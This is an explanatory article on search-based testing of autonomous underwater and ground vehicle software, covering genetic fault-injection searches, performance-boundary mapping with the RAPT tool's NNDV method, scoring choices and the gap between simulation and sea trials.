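# Searching for the conditions that make unmanned underwater and ground vehicles fail: how the tests are generated and what they show

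## What is searched, and what counts as a failure

Search-based testing uses an algorithm to look for conditions that make an unmanned vehicle's software fail. The algorithm proposes a set of conditions, a simulator runs a mission under them, and a scoring program grades the outcome. The algorithm then uses the grades to propose conditions more likely to cause a failure. Engineers use the method mainly before trials on real vehicles, because they can afford only a few such trials.

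The unmanned underwater vehicles (UUVs) discussed here are small robot submarines that carry out surveys without a crew or a tether. Unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) range from bomb-disposal robots to driverless cars. Both carry software for the mission and software for safety behaviour, meaning whatever the vehicle does to prevent harm or loss. A UUV steers round obstacles, keeps out of no-go areas and heads for its recovery point while it still has enough energy to get there. A ground vehicle avoids collisions, and some ground robots can right themselves after tipping over.

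These duties compete with each other and with the mission. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, give two examples. A vehicle whose software puts fuel economy above safety may pass too close to obstacles, and one whose software puts reaching its waypoints first may run out of fuel on the way home.

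Underwater vehicles are also hard to supervise. Radio and GPS signals barely penetrate seawater, so a submerged vehicle is mostly out of touch with its operators and has to surface to transmit data or fix its position by satellite. Between fixes it relies on inertial navigation, which estimates position by adding up measured accelerations and turns, so its errors accumulate. The vehicle that Mullins and colleagues simulated could detect obstacles within 100 metres, but a no-go area exists only on the map and returns no sonar echo, so a vehicle with a drifting position estimate can enter one while its software places it outside. In three runs of one scenario in their simulation, with random currents and drift, the vehicle succeeded completely once, returned safely without finishing its mission once, and finished its mission but broke a safety rule once. Nobody can step in when a vehicle fails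 like this at sea, and Stankiewicz (2022), in *Path Planning and Performance Evaluation Strategies for Marine Robotic Systems*, considers vehicle loss or mission failure likely unless the vehicle makes good decisions on board.

Test engineers have traditionally written field tests by hand, as short vignettes each testing one behaviour. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, argues that vignettes tend to miss what happens when several objectives are active at once, and that wanting to challenge a vehicle conflicts with wanting to get it back.

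### The search loop

The engineer first chooses the testing space, which defines the conditions that will vary and their ranges. The largest mission that Mullins searched had 18 such conditions, including the start time (which sets the tide), the opening time and length of a window for transmitting data, and the positions of five obstacles. A scenario is one complete setting of all 18. The simulator runs it, the scoring program records the scores, and the search algorithm chooses what to run next. Mullins's software, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), was developed at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and serves naval test ranges. It sends scenarios to a computing cluster in batches, so the algorithm learns from many results at once (ten thousand in the 18-condition search).

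The system under test is then a function from scenarios to scores:

$$F(X) = Y, \qquad X = [x_1, \dots, x_n], \quad Y = [y_1, \dots, y_m]$$

Each $x_i$ is the value of one condition and each $y_j$ is one measured outcome, such as the fuel used or the number of waypoints reached. The tester does not see the route planner, the controller or anything else inside $F$, so engineers call this black-box testing. The alternative is formal verification, which means reasoning about a mathematical model of the software. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), formal verification can prove that no failure exists, but it often cannot handle large systems. Black-box testing can handle large systems but cannot provide this proof.

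$F$ is strictly a function only if the simulation is deterministic. If currents and navigation errors vary at random, the same $X$ can give a different $Y$ each time, as in the three runs above. Mullins and colleagues repeated every scenario ten times in a study of noise. Doing so reveals this variation, but a fixed budget then covers only a tenth as many different scenarios.

That many runs can cover only a tiny part of the testing space. If each of the 18 conditions could take only ten values, there would be $10^{18}$ scenarios. Mullins submitted about a million runs per search, or one scenario in every $10^{12}$. At a million runs a day, a cluster would need about 2.7 billion years to run the full set. A million runs is enough for a complete grid with two values per condition ($2^{18} = 262{,}144$) but not for one with three ($3^{18}$, about 387 million). With two values per condition,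 a test could put an obstacle at either end of its range but nowhere in between.

Eighteen fixed numbers make a fairly small search space. Corso and colleagues treat the more general problem in which the conditions may change at every time step, so the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the run. A single condition that can take ten values at each of a hundred time steps already gives $10^{100}$ sequences.

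### From simulation to hardware

"Simulation" covers several kinds of test. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) sorts tests of driverless cars by which parts are real. In a software-in-the-loop test, the vehicle's software runs in a simulated world with simulated sensors and body. A hardware-in-the-loop test adds physical components to the simulation. A real-world test puts the whole vehicle on a track or, for a UUV, in the water.

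Some simulations replace the control software as well. Mullins trained a neural network to imitate a UUV's control software so that missions could run faster than real time. A failure found with the network counts as a failure of the original software only if that software also fails under the same conditions.

Large searches need thousands of runs or more, so they are done in simulation. A few of the scenarios may then be rerun on hardware. Transfer is the extent to which a simulated outcome recurs on the real vehicle. It is hard to judge because real vehicles do not behave exactly the same way on every run. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, give the example of a route planner that generates candidate routes at random. An engineer who controls the random number generator may be able to reproduce the planner's behaviour in isolation,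 but a complete vehicle is sensitive to its starting conditions, and exact repetition can be practically impossible. If a predicted failure does not appear in a single field run, that is therefore weak evidence that the simulator was wrong.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

The most modest aim is falsification, the search for any scenario that breaks a stated requirement. One such scenario proves that the requirement does not hold. A common variant looks for the failure most likely to occur in practice. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), these searches tend to converge on one failure, perhaps the most likely or the most severe, and leave the others unexplored. The Stanford AI Lab, in a plain-language account of the field, lists as an open problem how sure anyone can be that a system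 is safe when a search finds no failures.

One goal of a search is to map performance boundaries, the regions of the testing space where a small change in the scenario changes the performance mode. A performance mode is a class of outcomes, such as "mission completed but safety rule broken". In an example from Mullins and colleagues, an obstacle shifts from 0.80 to 0.79 along one axis of the map. The vehicle collides when the obstacle is in one position, but when it is in the other, the vehicle avoids the collision, calculates that the way round is too long for its remaining fuel, and heads for the recovery point. Two neighbouring scenarios with different modes, like these, form a boundary pair.

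The argument for searching near a boundary is that a test with a predictable result reveals little, while comparing two nearly identical scenarios with different outcomes narrows down the cause. Mullins adds that traditional worst-case testing can miss failures that occur under milder conditions. However, mapping a boundary takes more testing than necessary if someone only wants to know whether a requirement can fail, and some boundaries only separate one kind of failure from another.

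Estimating a failure probability is a different task because it requires an operational profile, which describes how often each condition occurs in actual use and is not part of the simulator. The probability is the expected share of failures when scenarios occur with those frequencies. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) presents this aim as including the others, since a method that estimates the probability also finds failing scenarios and can identify the most likely one. That holds where a trustworthy profile exists, but there may not be one for the currents and obstacles on a route that no vehicle has yet travelled.

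Confusing the first aim with the last does the most damage. Finding 300 failures in 1,000 runs does not show that the vehicle fails 30 per cent of the time, because the algorithm was choosing tests likely to cause failures. A better algorithm would have found more of them in the same vehicle.

The literature calls such tests "adversarial" in this sense. Corso and colleagues describe the search as an adversary that disturbs the environment to make the system fail, and the "adversarial" in RAPT's name fits the same picture. Usually no human attacker is involved. Zhong and colleagues distinguish this kind of testing from research on attacks, in which someone spoofs GPS signals or alters road signs, and they criticize attack research because most of the time no such attacker exists. They count fault injection (deliberately corrupting data or disabling components during a test) as a form of attack.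 But sensors also break on their own, so a test engineer has reason to inject faults even when no attacker is expected.

### Ways of choosing the next scenario

The simplest method is to draw every condition at random from its range. If failures fill one hundred-thousandth of the testing space, a million random runs will find only about ten failures. Random points also clump and leave gaps. A Sobol sequence places points by a fixed rule that spreads them evenly over the whole space, and engineers often use it as a baseline for judging more sophisticated methods. Neither method uses the results of earlier runs to choose later scenarios.

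Genetic algorithms use the results of earlier tests to generate new ones. They start with a population of random scenarios, run them all and score them. The scenarios that came closest to failure have the best chance of becoming parents. Each new scenario takes some of its conditions from one parent and some from the other (crossover), then a few values change at random (mutation). The cycle repeats for many generations. Corso and colleagues note that these algorithms rely largely on rules of thumb and are not guaranteed to converge on the right answer, though they can work well in very large testing spaces. Mullins objects that optimisers of this kind refine their solutions in one region and do not explore enough of the rest to characterise the vehicle.

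A surrogate model is a fast statistical approximation of the simulator. The algorithm fits it to the runs completed so far and uses it to predict the scores of scenarios it has not run. One popular type, the Gaussian process, also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which grows with distance from the completed runs. The algorithm can then screen thousands of candidates with little computation and simulate only those with bad predicted scores or very uncertain predictions. It refits the model with the new results and repeats the process. This is called Bayesian optimisation when the goal is to find the worst score. An algorithm that maps boundaries instead looks for places where the predicted score changes abruptly.

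The method suits simulations that take hours, but the computation needed to fit a standard Gaussian process as the surrogate grows with the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs require a thousand times the computation. For his large searches, Mullins replaced the Gaussian process with simpler estimates based on each scenario's nearest neighbours.

### Who decides what a failure is

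The test engineer defines what counts as a failure by writing the score that guides the search. Recording only whether the vehicle collided is usually not enough. A pass with 200 metres to spare and a pass with two metres to spare would get the same score, so the algorithm would have no guidance until it happened to find a collision. Corso and colleagues therefore describe a cost function that falls as the vehicle gets nearer to failure and drops below a set threshold exactly when the vehicle breaks the requirement. For collisions, the score is usually the miss distance, which is the shortest distance between the vehicle and the thing it should avoid during the test.

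For missions with many requirements, Mullins and colleagues use a score tree. At the bottom are measurements, such as the distance from a waypoint or the time of arrival. Thresholds turn these into yes-or-no results, and logical rules combine the results into two verdicts at the top, mission success and safety success, which together give four performance modes. People choose the thresholds, and changing one can change which runs count as failures. Some outcomes can't be classified this way. For example, they say an engineer has to judge whether turning for home with the survey unfinished was a prudent decision or a defect.

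A badly chosen score can waste an entire search. If the score is the miss distance alone and obstacle positions can vary, the algorithm can minimize the score by placing an obstacle on top of the recovery point, which reveals nothing about the software. Mullins had to discard invalid scenarios of this sort in roughly 150,000 of the million runs in one search and 117,000 in another, even though his algorithm was not looking for them.

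Driverless cars raise a similar problem with blame, since a search that counts every collision will fill up with cases in which another driver hits a car that is not at fault. Several of the methods surveyed by Zhong and colleagues therefore count only collisions for which the vehicle under test is responsible. That filter can be too strict. Zhong and colleagues point out that a car meant to be safer than a human driver should also avoid preventable accidents that others cause.

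Differences in units can also distort combined scores. If one part of a score is a clearance in hundreds of metres and another is a battery reserve between 0 and 1, the search will mostly respond to the clearance. Rescaling helps, but the engineer may not know the range of each quantity in advance.

Adding more scores does not solve this, because the same million runs are then spread across more modes and more boundaries between pairs of modes. Two yes-or-no scores give four modes and at most six boundaries, while seven give 128 modes and up to 8,128 boundaries.

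Mullins responds by not using a purpose-built cost function. He argues that designing one takes detailed knowledge of the mission and the software, and that a vehicle's performance changes so abruptly that there may be no gradual decline for a search to follow toward a failure. His algorithms instead look for these abrupt changes in the ordinary mission scores. The engineer no longer has to design a cost function but still chooses the scores and thresholds, and the search can find boundaries only in what those scores measure. For example, if a covert survey vehicle has no score for time spent on the surface, where others might detect it, a scenario that keeps it there for an hour can count as a complete success.

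## Genetic search over vehicle faults at the US Naval Research Laboratory

Engineers were already using genetic algorithms with purpose-built scores to test vehicle software in the early 1990s. Alan Schultz, John Grefenstette and Kenneth De Jong developed one such method at the US Naval Research Laboratory. They published *Adaptive Testing of Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* in 1992 and *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms* in 1993. The 1993 paper describes a search for combinations of faults that make a controller do something noteworthy. A controller is the program that turns sensor readings into commands for the engine and steering.

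Two of the three, Schultz and Grefenstette, also used genetic algorithms to build vehicle software. In *Using a Genetic Algorithm to Learn Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicles*, the algorithm improves the vehicle's behaviour. The testing work is fault injection in which the controller stays fixed and the algorithm chooses and refines the faults.

### Encoding a fault scenario

A fault scenario has to specify how the mission starts and what goes wrong during it. For a submersible, the starting conditions might be a depth of 20 metres, a northerly heading and a full battery. Each fault needs a component, a trigger and a size. For example, the depth sensor might read 3 metres too shallow once the vehicle passes below 30 metres, and the rudder might lose a third of its travel ten minutes into the mission.

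Triggers matter because the same fault can be harmless in open water but cause a collision during a tight turn. They also make the scenario depend on the controller, since one that never takes the vehicle below 30 metres won't set off the depth-sensor fault.

The number of scenarios grows quickly even with a short list of faults. Twenty faults that are either on or off give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and an engineer could simulate all of them without a search algorithm. If each fault can have one of ten trigger times and one of ten sizes, there are 1.9 million pairs and 1.14 billion triples, even with the starting conditions fixed.

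A genetic algorithm needs each scenario in a form that it can cut up and recombine. *Combining Genetic Algorithms and Simulation to Search for Failure Scenarios* (Mills, Dabrowski and colleagues, 2013) used the simplest form, a string of ones and zeros. The study, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested a simulated cloud-computing service, but its procedure applies to any simulator with numerical settings. The analyst gives each setting a minimum, a maximum and a step size, and the program assigns it enough bits to represent all its possible values. The cloud simulator's 129 settings, with about six values each, took up 334 bits and allowed roughly $10^{100}$ combinations.

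According to Mills and colleagues, the Naval Research Laboratory group tested two simulators, one of an autonomous aircraft and one of a submersible. Each simulator had its own language for describing fault scenarios, so the group tailored its encoding to each. The group also used its knowledge of the vehicles to modify the usual crossover and mutation steps.

This takes more work, but it avoids a weakness of plain bit strings. Suppose a fault's size runs from 0 to 7. One parent has size 3, which is 011 in binary, and the other has size 4, which is 100. If the algorithm cuts both strings after the first bit and swaps the ends, the children are 000, which is no fault, and 111, which is the largest possible fault, even though both parents had moderate faults. A crossover step written for fault scenarios can swap whole faults, so that a child inherits each one unchanged.

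After the work with these two simulators, *Automated Search-Based Robustness Testing for Autonomous Vehicle Software* kept the same form of scenario, in which a test case consists of initial conditions and a sequence of faults. It generated such cases both with a genetic algorithm and with a surrogate model.

### Producing the next generation

Mills and colleagues ran 200 copies of their simulator at a time on a computing cluster. Each copy ran one scenario and returned a number, which they call anti-fitness, measuring how badly the system had failed. In their study, anti-fitness was the share of users who gave up without getting any computing capacity.

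The algorithm then produces the next generation by selection, crossover and mutation. Crossover here swaps pieces of the parents' bit strings, and mutation flips occasional bits. The algorithm can also carry over unchanged a few of the scenarios that made the vehicle fail worst, so that the search doesn't lose them.

Crossover is attractive for fault searches because it can combine faults from different scenarios. One parent scenario may contain a compass error that takes the vehicle slightly off course, and the other a weak rudder that makes it turn late. In a child scenario with both faults, the vehicle may hit an obstacle that it narrowly missed in each parent.

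This only works if each fault does some visible harm alone. If a compass error and a weak rudder are harmless unless they occur together, a parent scenario with only one of them scores no better than a scenario without faults, so the algorithm does not favor it. The algorithm then finds the combination only by luck, as a random search would.

The scenarios in a generation also tend to become alike over time, because most of them descend from a few successful ones. Mills and colleagues countered this by raising the mutation rate when the scores in a generation became similar. Their program could also replace all or part of a generation with new random scenarios.

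### The smallest harmful set and the largest tolerable one

Schultz and colleagues applied their method to two problems. They looked for a minimal set of faults that degrades the vehicle's performance, and for a maximal set that the controller can tolerate without significant loss of performance. If $S$ is a set of faults, $|S|$ the number of faults in it, $P(S)$ the vehicle's performance with those faults and $T$ the lowest acceptable performance, one way to write the two problems is:

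$$\text{minimal-fault search: minimise } |S| \text{ subject to } P(S) < T$$

$$\text{maximal-fault search: maximise } |S| \text{ subject to } P(S) \ge T$$

A genetic algorithm ranks scenarios by a single score, so the engineer has to combine the performance lost with the number of faults. Suppose the score for a minimal-fault search is the performance lost, from 0 to 100, minus a penalty for each fault. One scenario has two faults and loses 60 points of performance, while another has seven faults and loses all 100. With a penalty of 5 per fault, they score 50 and 65, so the seven-fault scenario ranks higher. With a penalty of 15, they score 30 and −5, so the two-fault scenario ranks higher. If the penalty is above 30, both score below zero and rank below a mission with no faults.

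Counting faults is also crude, because a total engine failure and a one-centimetre error in the depth reading each count as one. In a maximal-fault search, the algorithm can then raise its score by adding faults too small to affect any controller. The score therefore has to account for the size of each fault, or the engineer has to set a minimum size.

These two searches are more useful to an engineer than a list of crashes. An engineer may learn nothing about the controller from a crash with nine simultaneous faults, since perhaps no controller could have saved the vehicle. The same doubt arises with driverless cars. In *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), the researchers checked some of the collisions they had found by hand and concluded that the software could have avoided them by manoeuvring correctly. A minimal-fault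 search makes this kind of check easier because there are fewer faults to consider, but the check is still necessary, since even a single fault, such as a complete loss of propulsion, can be too severe for any controller to handle.

The tolerated set shows where the design has margin. Suppose a submersible completes its mission with a weak thruster, noisy sonar and no satellite fixes, but fails with only a four-degree compass error. An engineer would then improve the compass, or how the controller checks it, before working on the thruster. A list of crashes might not identify the compass error as the cause, because it could appear each time among several other faults.

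A vehicle that tolerates a set of faults may still fail with only some of them, because faults can cancel out. If the compass error pushes the vehicle to the left and a rudder fault pushes it to the right, the vehicle may succeed with both and fail with either one alone. For the same reason, adding a fault to a harmful set can make it harmless. An engineer who wants to rely on a tolerated set of faults therefore has to test its subsets too.

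A genetic algorithm also can't guarantee that it has found the smallest harmful set of faults or the largest tolerated one. If the smallest harmful set it finds has three faults, it may have missed a harmful pair, which would make the vehicle look more robust than it is. If the largest tolerated set it finds has six faults, the controller may be able to tolerate seven, and the vehicle would then look less robust than it is.

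### Results, and the lack of a sea or flight trial

The group's aircraft tests found cases that exposed weaknesses in the controller, which suggested that the method could be an effective alternative to writing tests by hand. Schultz and colleagues report using it to find both the minimal and the maximal set of faults. The work is good evidence that a genetic algorithm could do this kind of search on the computers of the time, but much weaker evidence about real vehicles. The 1993 paper's abstract describes tests in a vehicle simulator and mentions no trial on a real aircraft or submersible, so the same faults might have had different effects in the air or at sea.

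Small fault sets would have been easier to test on a real submersible. A crew can disable one sensor and weaken one thruster, but reproducing nine faults with the right sizes and triggers is much harder, and the crew is more likely to lose the vehicle.

### Extreme cases and hand-made objectives

A search for only the worst outcome has a narrower aim than the paired searches. Davies, McMaster and Stark, at the Navy's aircraft test centre at Patuxent River, Maryland, proposed such a search in *The Use of Genetic Algorithms for Flight Test and Evaluation*. Their genetic algorithm was meant to find the test cases on which software performs worst. They wanted to test systems such as the Pilot's Associate, a set of cooperating expert systems meant to help a pilot in combat, for which they saw no rigorous test methods.

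When a genetic algorithm optimises a single score, it keeps breeding from its most extreme cases. After many generations, hundreds of recorded failures may be small variations on one scenario, all caused by the same defect. Girshfeld, Hulse and Irshad wanted to identify the distinct ways a system can fail, and in *Uncovering Hazards Using Multi-Objective Optimization to Explore the Faulty State-Space* they found that existing methods often generate essentially redundant scenarios. The paired searches share this problem, since a minimal-fault search can return the same two faults a hundred times with slightly different triggers. Mullins avoids it by searching for performance boundaries instead of the worst score.

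One remedy, which Mills and colleagues recommend, is to fix each failure and search again. Their repeated searches found failure scenarios that nobody had known about. This works because each fix removes the extreme case that the search had been converging on. But engineers have to understand and repair one defect before they learn about the next, which is slow if the test is meant to decide whether the vehicle is ready.

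A quicker remedy is to reward diversity during the search. Humeniuk (2021) built AmbieGen, a framework that generates diverse scenarios to reveal faults in autonomous systems. It uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives, one of which is how far the system departs from its expected behaviour. NSGA-II favours scenarios that no other scenario beats on every objective at once, rather than adding the objectives together. Where one objective measures novelty, the search can therefore keep a moderately bad but unusual failure alongside a catastrophic but familiar one. A 2026 genetic search on convoy software also rewards both severity and diversity.

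Some evidence suggests that a genetic search can avoid converging on one kind of failure. *AV-FUZZER* (2020) describes a search for failures in driving software that combines a genetic algorithm with a local search and random restarts. It found five distinct types of failure within 20 hours, while existing techniques found at most two in 200 hours. Two of the five resembled real accidents that companies had reported to the California Department of Motor Vehicles. The comparison is between complete tools, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the restarts. It also depends on how the researchers divided the failures into types.

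The objection about manual work is harder to answer. Mills and colleagues note that their method needs only one measure of failure and no rigorous statement of what the system should do. One measure was enough for a cloud service, where the share of users turned away captures most of what matters. For a vehicle that has to balance safety, energy and the mission, someone still has to decide how much weight to give each. Rewarding diversity also requires the engineer to define how different two scenarios are. If difference is measured by starting position, the algorithm may collect a hundred scenarios that start far apart but all fail because of the same compass fault.

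## Mapping where a simulated underwater mission turns from success to failure

The genetic searches needed someone to decide how bad each failure is, but a search for performance boundaries only has to detect that two outcomes differ. Mullins designed the algorithms of RAPT, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, around this idea.

RAPT works in two phases. The search phase runs scenarios in batches and places each new batch where the outcomes of earlier runs differ. The identification phase sorts the finished runs into performance modes and matches close neighbours from different modes into boundary pairs. Engineers can use the pairs to diagnose the software. Mullins also suggests rerunning them to check a new version, because outcomes near a boundary are the most sensitive to changes in the software. He further suggests using distance from the boundaries to help choose tests for a real vehicle,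 because engineers can be more confident about a scenario's outcome the farther it lies from any boundary.

### Choosing the next batch

RAPT first rescales every condition to run from 0 to 1, so that start times and obstacle positions can enter the same distance calculation. The search then goes as follows:

1. Draw a first batch of $L$ scenarios at random, run them and record their scores.
2. Draw a larger set of candidate scenarios at random, without running them.
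3. Give each candidate a value, using the completed runs nearest to it.
4. Run the $L$ candidates with the highest values, add the results to the record and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The value of a candidate $X$ is

$$M(X) = \sigma_K(X)^{g} \cdot d_K(X)^{v}$$

Here $\sigma_K$ is the variation in score among the $K$ completed runs nearest to the candidate, and $d_K$ is their average distance from it. The first term steers the search toward scenarios where outcomes change, and the second keeps it from repeating the same few scenarios. The exponents $g$ and $v$ set the balance between the two terms. Mullins calls the method nearest-neighbour density and variance, or NNDV.

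Many mission scores are categories, such as success and failure, which have no variance in the usual sense. For these, RAPT uses a measure called unalikeability:

$$u = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} c(x_i, x_j)}{n^2 - n}$$

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of the $n$ neighbours, and $c$ is 1 if the two outcomes differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a candidate has five neighbours, of which three succeeded and two failed. Pairing each success with each failure gives six differing pairs, or 12 counting both orders. Five neighbours form 20 ordered pairs, so the unalikeability is 12/20 = 0.6. A four-to-one split gives 8/20 = 0.4, and five matching outcomes give 0.

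The exponents can change which candidate runs first. Suppose candidate A has a three-to-two split at an average distance of 0.1, and candidate B has a four-to-one split at an average distance of 0.2. With both exponents at 1, A scores 0.06 and B scores 0.08, so B ranks higher. Raising $g$ to 2 changes the scores to 0.036 for A and 0.032 for B, so A ranks higher.

Mullins compared NNDV with three other methods on artificial functions whose boundaries he knew. On a three-dimensional function with five outcome categories, 12.2 per cent of the NNDV samples lay near a boundary after 3,000 runs. The figure was 7.4 per cent for a version with a Gaussian process in place of the nearest neighbours, 4.2 per cent for an established adaptive method called LOLA-Voronoi, and 3.5 per cent for a Sobol sequence. LOLA-Voronoi's figure was low probably because its designers meant it to reduce a model's error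 everywhere and not just at sudden changes. NNDV converged after 12,100 runs, the Gaussian process version after 21,300, and Sobol after 26,200.

Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) give a reason for looking at disagreement directly in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*. A Gaussian process with the usual smooth settings tends to smooth out a sudden jump in the score, which puts the boundary in the wrong place. They instead train a classifier to separate the two outcomes. Their algorithm generates candidates along the classifier's estimated boundary and picks a well-spread subset as the next batch.

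RAPT has no such spreading step. It ranks the candidates individually and takes the top $L$, without updating their distance terms until the whole batch has run. Many scenarios in a large batch can therefore fall in the same few gaps.

### Small failure regions inside apparently safe ones

The formula multiplies its two terms, so a candidate whose neighbours all have the same outcome gets a value of 0, however far away those neighbours are. Changing the exponents doesn't help, because 0 raised to any positive power is still 0. A large untested area surrounded by successes therefore ranks below a well-tested spot where one neighbour's outcome differs from the rest.

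The search can miss failures that occur only in a small pocket of the testing space. Suppose the pocket fills one hundred-thousandth of the space and the first batch has 10,000 random scenarios. The chance that at least one of them lands in the pocket is about 9.5 per cent. If none does, neighbouring scenarios in that area all have the same outcome, and later batches reach the pocket only by luck or because it lies beside a boundary the search is already following. Evenly spread runs would keep sampling the pocket in proportion to its size.

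Once a run does land there, the method is good at following up the rare failure, though it is poor at finding the first one. A lone failure among distant successes produces candidates with an unalikeability of 0.4 and a large distance term, so they rank near the top of the next batch.

Mullins did see the search spread out in the two-dimensional tests, once it had covered the boundaries completely. This was probably because few candidates with mixed neighbours were left by then, so candidates with a value of 0 filled the rest of each batch. With 18 conditions, a search would use up its budget long before that point.

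An engineer could add a small constant to the disagreement term so that isolation always has some effect. A larger first batch would also help, as would reserving part of the scenario budget for even coverage. Mullins reserved scenarios this way when he prepared the later water trials, using 30,000 of 150,000 for a global search.

### Conditions that hardly matter

The distance term works poorly when some conditions don't affect the outcome. Two scenarios may be far apart by this measure only because an irrelevant obstacle has moved, and the search then wastes runs exploring that difference.

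RAPT deals with this by multiplying each condition by its importance before measuring distances. To estimate importance, it fits a classification tree, a model that predicts the outcome through a series of yes-or-no questions about the conditions, and calculates how much each condition contributes to the predictions. Suppose two scenarios differ by 0.5 in the position of a minor obstacle and by 0.05 in start time, so the ordinary distance between them is about 0.50. If the obstacle's position has an importance of 0.02 and the start time an importance of 1, the scaled distance is about 0.05, nearly all of it from the start time.

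Different scores can depend on different conditions, so RAPT fits a separate tree for each score, calculates a value for the candidate on each score and averages these values. The average is therefore 0 only if the candidate's neighbours match on every score.

To test the scaling, Mullins added up to ten irrelevant conditions to the three-dimensional function and gave each search 10,000 runs. The share of samples near a boundary fell by about 90 per cent without scaling, which left the search no better than a Sobol sequence. With scaling, the share fell by about 15 per cent.

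However, scaling can make small failure regions even harder to find, because the importance estimates come from the runs completed so far and may miss a condition that matters in only a few scenarios. A small obstacle has no effect in open water but may trap the vehicle at the mouth of a narrow channel. If few runs have put it there, the tree gives its position a low importance, and the search then treats a scenario with the obstacle at the mouth as nearly the same as one with it in open water.

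### From finished runs to boundary pairs

After the search, RAPT identifies which performance modes occurred. Yes-or-no verdicts define the modes directly. For continuous scores, RAPT uses mean-shift clustering, which groups scores that bunch together and does not need the number of groups in advance.

The same mode can occur in separate parts of the testing space. For example, a vehicle might abandon its mission when the current is too strong or when a barrier blocks its way. RAPT therefore uses a second clustering method, DBSCAN, to split each mode into connected groups of scenarios. DBSCAN joins points that lie close together, whatever the shape of the group.

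It then finds each scenario's nearest neighbour in every other mode. Two scenarios form a boundary pair if they are closer together than a threshold distance. Points lie farther apart in testing spaces with more conditions, so no fixed threshold suits every space, and RAPT instead keeps a set percentage of the closest pairs. The dissertation gives this setting as the 20th percentile in one place and the 80th in another. The first would keep the closest fifth of the pairs and the second four fifths, so the reported number of samples on each boundary is hard to interpret.

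### The 18-condition mission

The main test of RAPT was a simulated survey in an area three kilometres square. The vehicle had to visit three survey areas in a set order, wait in each, and surface in a transmission area within a time window. It also had to stay inside the operating area, avoid five obstacles and a no-go area, and reach a recovery point 15 metres in radius. Two of the obstacles were barriers 700 metres long. The tidal current peaked at three metres per second, the vehicle's top speed, so at some start times the vehicle could make no headway against it.

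Mullins submitted one million runs with a Sobol sequence, of which about 850,000 were valid, and another million with the scaled search, of which about 883,000 were valid. The most common outcome was safety success, in which the vehicle breaks no safety rule but does not finish its mission. Compared with the Sobol sequence, the scaled search ran fewer scenarios with this outcome and more with the two rare ones, mission success (the vehicle finishes its mission but breaks a safety rule) and total success. The share of samples on the most common boundary, between safety success and total failure, fell by 20 per cent, and the shares on the other boundaries rose by at least half.

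The adaptive samples also lay about 10 per cent closer to a boundary on average than the Sobol samples, and the boundary pairs themselves were 4 to 8 per cent closer together. Even small reductions like these take many more runs in 18 dimensions if a search spreads its runs evenly, because the typical distance between neighbours falls only with the 18th root of the number of runs. By that rule, an evenly spread search would need about 6.7 times as many runs to reduce distances by 10 per cent, and about 2.1 and 4.5 times as many to reduce them by 4 and 8 per cent. This rough rule suggests that the adaptive search saved a good deal of computing.

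The two scenarios in a pair can still differ noticeably in several conditions at once, and an engineer then has to work out which difference caused the change in outcome. Mullins equates a distance of 0.01 with a difference of about 27 minutes in start time or 457 metres in obstacle position. Those figures can't come from simply rescaling the ranges, since a hundredth of the twelve-hour range of start times is about seven minutes, so they are best taken as orders of magnitude.

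The vehicle used a potential field to steer, a method in which the target attracts the vehicle and obstacles repel it. It can get stuck where these forces cancel out. In the first of two example pairs, the vehicle follows the same route in both scenarios until it meets a barrier. In one scenario it finds its way round and completes everything, and in the other it gets stuck and fails on both counts.

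The second pair of scenarios is less obvious. In both, the vehicle fails to get past the barriers and gives up to transmit its data. With the longer transmission window, it stays safe but doesn't finish the survey. When the window is shorter, the vehicle leaves earlier and wastes less energy at the barriers, so it has enough left to finish the survey. On the way home, however, it gets stuck between the barriers and the no-go area, and as its energy runs down, its emergency rules send it straight through the no-go area. An engineer writing separate tests for transmission, navigation and energy would have been unlikely to think of this.

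The team had designed the vehicle's software to make suboptimal decisions so that the four modes would occur in more even proportions. This was reasonable because a test of whether the search can map boundaries needs boundaries to find, but it also made the task easier. With well-designed software, failures may occur only in a few small regions of the test space, which the NNDV formula handles worst. The case study therefore doesn't show how RAPT would compare with even coverage on a vehicle that rarely fails.

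Mullins also had no independent map of the true boundaries in this mission. He could measure how close together the pairs were but not what fraction of the boundaries the search had missed.

### When the same scenario ends differently

The 18-condition study used a deterministic simulation. With random currents and navigation errors, the boundary between success and failure becomes a band in which repeated runs of the same mission can succeed or fail.

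Mullins tested how wrong outcomes near a boundary affect the adaptive search, using a two-dimensional function. The chance of a wrong outcome was one half on the boundary and fell with distance along a bell curve. When the band of unreliable outcomes was narrow, the search still found the right places and returned tighter boundaries than a Sobol sequence. Its advantage shrank as the band widened, and at a standard deviation of about 0.35, in a space one unit wide, the search fell back to even coverage.

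When the bands overlap everywhere, every candidate has mixed neighbours, so the formula's disagreement term is about the same for all of them. The ranking then depends only on distance, which spreads the runs evenly. Mullins considers this appropriate because there are no boundaries left to follow.

Errors scattered across the whole testing space harm the search more. When Mullins raised the rate of random wrong outcomes from 0 to 10 per cent, the search performed much worse, although it still outperformed Sobol. At a 10 per cent error rate, the chance that at least one of five neighbours has a wrong outcome is about 41 per cent, so about four in ten candidates in a uniform region would appear to be near a boundary.

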